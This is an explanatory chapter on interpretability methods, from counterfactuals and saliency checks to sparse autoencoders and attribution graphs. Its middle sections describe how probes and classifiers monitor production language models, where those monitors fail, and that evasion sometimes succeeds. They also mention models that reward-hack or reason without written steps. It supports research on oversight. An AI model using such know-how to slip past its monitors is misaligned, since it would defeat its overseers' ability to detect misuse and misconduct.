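The applicant may care less about how the score breaks down than about what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering with the smallest change to the input that produces the desired result. They saw this as a way to help people understand and contest decisions without having to explain the software's internal logic. The program searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

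λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score, d is the distance from the original input x, and λ grows until the score is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that entry typically varies between people.

Suppose the applicant would reach 0.50 either by owing £14,000 or by earning £65,000. If debts typically vary by £4,000 and incomes by £10,000, the first change has a distance of 6,000/4,000 = 1.5 and the second 25,000/10,000 = 2.5. The program would therefore report that the bank would have granted the loan if the debt had been £14,000. The applicant might find the other answer more useful, for instance if they already have an offer of a better-paid job, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals.

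They tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. The results depended heavily on the measure of distance. With a plain squared distance, one counterfactual changed a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Scaling the distances removed such absurd values. The counterfactuals for both Black students among the five examples then changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that race had no effect, because each counterfactual covers only some of the inputs on which a decision depends. The method is also unreliable for images, where the smallest change that alters the output is often a pattern of barely visible specks that no real photograph would contain.

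### Do the maps depend on the network?

Researchers used to choose between saliency methods partly by whether the maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps reflect what a network has learned. If they do, they should change when the learning is removed. The researchers took trained image classifiers, including the large Inception v3, and replaced their weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training examples, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

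Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training, so an engineer debugging a network with such a map could be studying the outlines in the photograph rather than what the network learned.

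Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. A bird's shape was still visible in its maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation with the original scores, counting plus and minus signs, fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture stays visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

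*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task, so *Sanity Checks* did not settle which methods are good. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object and passed. Researchers can use randomisation to catch a map that doesn't depend on the network for a given task, but a method that passes may still be wrong in other ways.

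### What an attribution cannot predict

People often read more into attributions than the definitions support. They take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help, and a score of zero to mean that the input makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such conclusions can be no better than random guesses.

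Their theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear", which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also has two assumptions:

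- The input in question can vary over some range around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple straight-line behaviour of many kinds outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now suppose that someone uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising the income raises the score" and "raising the income lowers it". Call the rate at which they recognise the second hypothesis when it is true the sensitivity, and the corresponding rate for the first the specificity, each measured on the worst case among the possible models. Then

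specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can beat that trade-off.

For a model with a single input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x minus the output at the baseline. Curves through the same two points can be rising or falling at x, so the attribution doesn't determine whether the model's output is rising or falling there.

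Worst cases might be rare among networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and compared what the attributions suggested with what happened when they varied one input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, where each pixel counted as a separate input, every method did about as well as guessing.

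Despite the theorem, a Shapley value is still a correct division of the difference from the baseline, attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. People can also test a specific question by running the model many times. In one of the paper's examples, a watermark covers ten pixels of an X-ray and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would then detect the model's sensitivity to the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the maker of a system can often test the few inputs that matter most.

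### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and banks should stop relying on explanations of opaque models and use models that people can read directly. A separate explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are.

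Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Their approximation used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race, rather than on race itself.

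Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules about age and past crimes, which she reports is equally accurate. A defendant could check these rules by hand, but COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. Rudin considers it a myth that accurate models must always be complex, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed problems in the data.

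This argument is strong for lending and bail, where a bank or court could publish a short table of points instead of using SHAP. It is harder to apply to language and images, because a single pixel or word fragment means little alone and nobody has yet built an interpretable model that matches the best large networks. Rudin believes vision models can include some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, but most of her evidence comes from tabular data.

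Guide Labs has tried to narrow the gap for language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model Steerling-8B, which was trained on text labelled with over 33,000 concepts. A layer just before the output expresses each possible token's score as a sum of contributions from concepts plus an unexplained remainder. Training also includes text with hidden words, so removing a word to measure its effect does not give the model an unfamiliar kind of input. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

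Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading models, and its makers do not claim that people can understand all of it. Most of the network comes before the concept layer and remains opaque. The concept labels may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. The label would then mislead readers even though the model's sums were exact.

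### Attribution for language models

A language model's input includes the words it has already written, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows how this makes attribution scores easy to misread. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". In a test with 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such scores that the question hardly mattered.

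The mistake could also lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document. If an engineer scores the model's own words along with the document, those words may get most of the credit, and the engineer may adjust how the model generates text. Holding those words fixed and scoring only the document might instead reveal a passage that misled the model.

Many methods for tracing an answer to its source documents resemble LIME. *SelfCite* (2025) describes ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences, measures how likely the model is to still give its original answer, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each removal requires another run of the model, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed. Another approach uses less computation by reading the model's attention weights, which control how much information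 it takes from each earlier token. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), this works for some models and is very inaccurate for others.

A sentence can support an answer without influencing it, because the model may have already known the fact. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences a method picked had a limited effect, since models can write plausible text from memory. An accurate citation is useful to a reader but doesn't show an engineer how the model arrived at its answer.

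Newer methods also follow influence through the words the model has already written. One, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), beat the simpler approach in all 40 faithfulness tests on two models with 8 billion weights each, by 11% on average. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) criticises one type of faithfulness test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. If a method gives every token a high score, the test keeps more of the text, and the method can appear more faithful than it is.

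Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined whether attribution helps to debug realistic failures. They collected 926 failures by small models on tests of instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on course. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the input, to find out why the model preferred the wrong one. They found a clear pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the test, or about a fifth overall. Even then, the attributions were informative for only some failures. In its present form, the method is one of several tools an engineer can use, and it does not apply to most failures.

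### Finding misleading cues

Attribution is most convincing when it shows that a model relies on something it should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, with 94% test accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of a new set of websites, compared with 69.0% for a version trained without many of these cues. The flawed version had scored higher on the original test posts, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier.

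In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students suggested that the classifier might be using the snow, and afterwards 25 did.

Researchers can also test attribution methods against a known answer by planting cues in the data. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with an artificial shortcut that became increasingly common in the training data. As the classifiers came to depend on the shortcut, the paper's method gave less weight to the real content of the images. The method's scores correlated with the classifiers' accuracy on images without the shortcut, at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

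Finding an unknown cue in a large system is harder, because someone has to notice a pattern across many maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a program that groups similar maps, so an engineer can review a model's typical strategies instead of thousands of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes statistical tests across whole datasets, because most analyses still cover one image at a time.

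A classifier can make mistakes because a cue it relies on is missing from the input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch that researchers had added to the training pictures. It then mistook many sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason because the patch was not in those pictures, so the researchers had to trace the error back to the training data.

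### Missing steps

Rudin observes that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog are almost identical.

The bus network shows why this matters for a repair. For the scene with flashing lights and a held-up vehicle, the baseline can be the scene with nobody held up. Integrated Gradients then gives the held-up vehicle −2.5 before the update, when the car waits, and −1.8 after it, when the car drives on. An engineer comparing the two versions would see the vehicle's influence shrink just when the car began to give way to it. With an empty road as the baseline, the attribution of the lights falls from +4 to +2.6, which is a better clue. But both inputs feed both inner units, so even with the right baseline, the engineer has to examine the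 units themselves to find that the cause is a lower weight on h₁.

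## Detectors that watch a model's internal activity in use

An attribution method explains an output that someone has already selected. A company whose model answers millions of requests a day must also find the outputs that need explaining, and no team can read them all. Google and Anthropic use probes to help find them. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a network's activations, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack.

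Probes are among the simplest tools in interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, advises researchers to start with simple methods such as probing and to design new ones only if those fail.

### How a linear probe works

Developers build a linear probe in five steps:

1. They collect examples and label each one, for instance 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one.
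2. They run the model on every example and record the activations at a chosen layer. Each token yields a list of numbers, h, which has thousands of entries in a large model.
3. A training algorithm finds a list of weights w, one per activation, and a single number b, the bias, that make the probe's scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay the same.
4. For each new input, the probe computes the score σ(w·h + b). Here w·h means multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
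5. The developers set a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also causes more false alarms.

The invented bus network from earlier has only two inner activations, h₁ and h₂. A probe for flashing lights could have the weights 4 and 0 and a bias of −2. Its score is 0.12 when h₁ is 0, 0.88 when h₁ is 1 and 0.998 when h₁ is 2. Since h₁ is above zero only when the lights are flashing, a threshold of 0.5 classifies all three situations in the earlier table correctly. In a large network, the evidence for a property may be spread over many activations, which a probe can combine in its weighted sum.

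A probe needs very little extra computation because it reads activations the model has already computed to answer the user. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate the amount for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

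### Scoring a whole conversation

A linear probe scores each token, but developers need a single judgment about the whole conversation. Averaging the scores, the obvious solution, works poorly when a long text contains a short harmful passage.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and w·h + b is −1 for ordinary tokens and +5 for suspicious ones. A combined value above zero raises an alarm, because σ(0) is 0.5. The table compares a prompt with ten suspicious tokens in a row with a harmless prompt in which one token happens to score +5.

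| How the probe combines the scores | Ten suspicious tokens in a row | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.94 (no alarm) | −0.99 (no alarm) |
| Highest single token | +5 (alarm) | +5 (false alarm) |
| Highest value of a moving average | +4.99 (alarm) | +2 (false alarm) |
| Highest average over any ten tokens in a row | +5 (alarm) | −0.4 (no alarm) |

The moving average in the third row gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average. It stores only one number between tokens, so it is convenient for live use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the method in the last row to probing, in experiments on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Developers can also use an attention probe, which learns from the activations how much weight to give each token.

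### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. The developers send every alarm to a slower, more careful check, which keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
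|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms from the probe | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Alarms left after the second check | about 86 | about 100 |

Fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms are true, so a human reviewer would have to read about 112 of them to find one harmful request. After the second check, almost half the remaining alarms are true. The second check examines only about one request in a thousand, so it can use far more compute per request than the probe. But it cannot catch the ten harmful requests that the probe missed, and it wrongly dismisses four or five that the probe flagged.

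This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that the second is as accurate on requests the probe flagged as on any others. A student's question about a famous computer virus may well mislead both. If the second check also wrongly flagged 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the final alarms would be true.

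Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked the same exchanges. A probe agreed less with a separate classifier model than two separate models agreed with each other. A probe and a separate model together also let through fewer harmful answers than two separate models did. This is some evidence that the errors of a probe and a separate model overlap less than those of two separate models, though the experiment does not show that they are independent.

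The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. When they did, the user received an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is a milder consequence than a refusal or a suspended account.

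### Google's probes for Gemini

The most detailed public account of probes built for a commercial product is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates below come from the researchers' test data, not from the deployed system.

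Malicious cybersecurity requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. A probe trained only on attacks and everyday chat might learn to recognise security topics instead of harmful intent. The researchers therefore included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past data breach happened or a request to check code for weaknesses. Security experts chose and labelled the short examples.

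The probes were trained on short prompts, but Gemini also accepts very long ones. To test whether the probes also worked on long prompts, the researchers combined requests with the contents of several code repositories. The harmless test prompts made this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | False alarms on short hard negatives | Weighted error over all tests |
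|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.53% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 2.04% |

The linear probe that averaged its scores missed almost every harmful long prompt. The moving average caught nearly all of them but raised far more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe combines an attention probe with the ten-token windows described above. It passes the activations through a small network, then takes weighted averages within each window and keeps the highest result.

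The last row shows the results of instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request. Its overall error was somewhat lower than the selected probe's, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

The weighted error can hide a serious weakness in a detector. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The averaging probe therefore has a weighted error of only 6.18%, although it is almost useless on long prompts. A regulator who received that figure alone would learn little about where the detector fails.

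Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. They accepted the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the uncertain cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone. One combination outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

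### Anthropic's detectors

The Gemini study covers only what users send to the model. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe that also monitors the model's answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. The probe is part of a safeguard meant to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Training a probe to check unfinished answers is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to score those sentences as harmful. The researchers averaged w·h + b over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in proportion to e raised to that average. A position with an average of +3 then counts about 148 times as much as one at −2. A low score on a harmless opening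 therefore adds very little to the training loss, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

The probe reads all the model's layers, and it performed worse when the researchers gave it fewer. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information. It did better than a separate classifier model and nearly as well as a second classifier about three times the size of the first. It was also more likely to flag harmless scientific requests.

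From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the whole system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", a trial that runs alongside the existing service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about a fortieth of the computation that the researchers' earlier single classifier needed to check every exchange.

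At these rates, 10 million queries would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the queries were harmful, as in the example above, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes. A low refusal rate means the safeguard rarely gets in users' way, but it doesn't measure how often a refusal is justified.

Anthropic also has a detector that reuses the model's computation without a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each response, Claude Fable 5 receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The model writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the system still has the stored results of processing the conversation.

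At a false alarm rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which may be wrong. A 1% false alarm rate would also produce about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations, so people could review only the highest-priority ones. But the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and Zhang and colleagues have used it to improve other classifiers.

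Probes can also monitor for misconduct by the model itself, such as "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies such cheating and trained probes to detect it in real time (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

Detectors of this kind may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly, which developers can do with probes or by translating activations into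 text.

### When live traffic differs from the training data

Developers train a probe on examples collected at one time, but users keep finding new ways to use a model. The failure on long prompts shows how badly a probe can perform on inputs unlike its training examples.

When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data of an attention probe, the share of harmful long prompts that it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%. Training became 22 times as expensive, because the activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. The probe that the researchers selected did almost as well overall after training on short prompts alone, so a better way of combining token scores can make up for some of the missing long prompts.

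The researchers also gave part of the design work to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between a plain attention probe and the best possible result. Its best designs also relied on the highest-scoring tokens. The differences between the leading probes were too small to establish which was best, and none did best on every kind of test.

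These remedies work for a change developers have anticipated. To make their tests more realistic, the researchers set the thresholds using harmless non-coding requests, then measured false alarms on coding requests. They could do this because they knew Gemini's users write code. Developers cannot build a test set for a use nobody has thought of, so they must look for it in live traffic.

A threshold can also flag a different share of conversations in use than in the data used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. The lower rates were convenient for users but may mean more missed harm, and the rates could equally have risen. Developers therefore need to keep checking samples of live traffic, including conversations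 that raised no alarm.

A probe's weights are also fitted to the activations of one version of the model, and retraining the model can change what those activations mean. The probe will still produce scores, but its old error rates can't be relied on until the developers test it again. Researchers at both companies also found that people who try to evade detection can sometimes succeed.

### Detecting with the model's own neurons

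Training a probe requires labelled examples, which developers may not have when a new kind of misuse appears. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's existing neurons can serve as detectors without further training. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the model's running computation.

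They looked for a neuron that matched a given kind of harmful text by examining the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, an automatically written description of it, and an estimate of its contribution to the model's output. An AI agent or a simple search for similar descriptions then picked the matching neurons. The neuron's activation serves as the score, so nobody has to fit w and b.

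In tests on open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This ranking is plausible because a trained probe can combine evidence from thousands of activations and adjust to the exact distinction its developers care about, while a neuron responds to whatever the model happened to learn. The earlier finding that many neurons respond to several unrelated things is another reason for caution, although Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

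Neurons could be most useful in the first days after a problem is discovered. Engineers could select a few, search recent traffic for text that activates them, and have people label the results. They could then use those labels to train a probe. Even using a neuron as a detector requires some labelling, to choose a sensible threshold and estimate how many alarms are false.

### What an alarm leaves unexplained

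A probe takes little enough computation to run on every request. The people who care for a system can therefore notice a known kind of problem while it is happening, instead of waiting for complaints.

A probe finds only what its developers trained it to find. Once Waymo's engineers knew that their cars sometimes moved off in front of school buses, they could in principle have trained a probe on recordings of those scenes to look for further cases. Before the first incident, they would have had no examples to train on and little reason to look for that fault. Likewise, a detector for cyberattacks does not detect bad medical advice. Broader methods such as self-assessment can pick up some unexpected problems, but only those the model recognises.

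An alarm also does not explain why the model acted as it did. In the scene where the updated bus network drives on despite flashing lights, the probe for those lights gives a correct score of 0.88. But the probe reads h₁, and setting h₁ to zero did not change the network's decision to drive on.

Knowing that the information is present can still narrow an investigation. After seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in May 2026, the recall filing left open whether the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised other hazards too highly. If a reliable probe found the construction zone in a car's activations, a complete failure of perception would be less likely. Engineers would still need an intervention to find out whether the part of the network that chooses the path used that information. A probe that found nothing would be harder to interpret,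 since the network might hold the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

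## Taking the computation apart into features and circuits

A probe can show that a network holds a piece of information, but learning what the network does with it requires following the computation step by step. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this for whole networks. Elhage and colleagues (2021, quoted by the forum writer testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026) compared it to reconstructing readable source code from a program's machine code. They hoped to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet.

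Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives a more practical reason. Engineers who don't know why a network behaves as it does find it hard to diagnose and fix its failures or certify that it is safe.

### Superposition

For years, the obvious first step, working out what each neuron does, seemed hopeless. In the most famous example, which Nick Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand.

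Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. According to this theory, each concept is represented by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm because most concepts are absent from any one input.

In a small invented example, a network has to represent three concepts with two activations, which can be negative. It uses the pattern (1, 0) for a school bus, (−0.5, 0.87) for a cyclist and (−0.5, −0.87) for roadworks. To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero.

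| Scene | Activations | Reading for bus | Reading for cyclist | Reading for roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| School bus and cyclist | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can tell the three concepts apart as long as they rarely occur together. An engineer who watched only the first activation could not tell a cyclist from roadworks, because that activation is −0.5 for both.

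The evidence for superposition in language models was mixed from early on. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes probes for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It reports that early layers represented many properties in overlapping combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed to specialise in a single property. Still, most researchers took superposition to mean that they had to untangle a network before they could study it.

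### How a sparse autoencoder works

A feature is a direction in a network's activations, or a unit, that corresponds to a recognisable concept. In the example above, the patterns for bus, cyclist and roadworks would be features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes the activations x and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary:

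f = max(0, W(x − c) + b)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those values:

x̂ = Df + c

Training sets all the numbers in W, D, b and c. Each column of D is one feature's pattern. The dictionary has many more features than x has entries, but on any one input nearly all of them should be zero. The training algorithm therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

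The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Suppose the decoder has learned the three patterns from the example, c is zero, and λ is 0.2. The next table compares three ways to describe (1, 0), the activations for a school bus.

| Values for bus, cyclist and roadworks | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
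| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Without the penalty, the first description would be as good as the second, even though it includes a cyclist and roadworks that aren't there. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder uses only the bus feature but makes its value slightly too small. The penalty thus keeps descriptions short but introduces some error, which later designs reduce but don't remove.

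Developers can train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should find. This is its main advantage over a probe, which requires labelled examples of the property to be detected. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that the method could extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at a time on average.

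### Labelling features and testing the labels

After training, the features are numbered columns without names. To label one, a researcher or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and proposes a description. The course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* describe the best-known example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature that was strongly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

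Such a label is based only on a correlation between a feature and some inputs. To test whether the feature affects the output, researchers change its value from f to v while the model runs, by adding (v − f) times the feature's pattern to the activations. When Templeton and colleagues raised the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

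Raising the feature to ten times its normal maximum shows that it can influence what the model writes about. This is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because the model never reaches that level by itself. A more informative test is to write down what should change if the feature's label is right, then switch the feature off in a text where it is active at its usual strength.

### From features to circuits

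Even a perfect list of active features would not show how they combine to produce an answer. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which map the circuit behind a model's response to one prompt. A language model alternates layers of neurons with attention layers. The researchers first build a replacement model by training a dictionary of features to imitate the layers of neurons. Where the imitation differs from the original on that prompt, they add the difference back as an error term, so the replacement model produces the same output as the original.

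The nodes of the graph are the active features, the words of the prompt, the possible next words and the error terms. An edge between two nodes estimates how much the earlier one contributed to the later one. The researchers calculate these estimates with the attention pattern held fixed, which makes the contributions additive. The graph therefore doesn't show why the model attended to one word instead of another.

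The invented bus network is small enough to draw such a graph without approximation. In the scene with flashing lights and a held-up vehicle, both inner units have the value 1. After the update, h₁ contributes 0.8 × 1 = +0.8 to the score and h₂ contributes −1 × 1 = −1, so the score is −0.2 and the car drives on. Before the update, the edge from h₁ was +1.5 and every other edge was the same. Input attribution made this change hard to see because both inputs pass through both units.

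A real graph has too many nodes to read, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They group by hand the features that have similar labels. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the features' activity inside that model.

In one of their examples, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, or it could simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. There was also a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features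 with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised the pair of cities.

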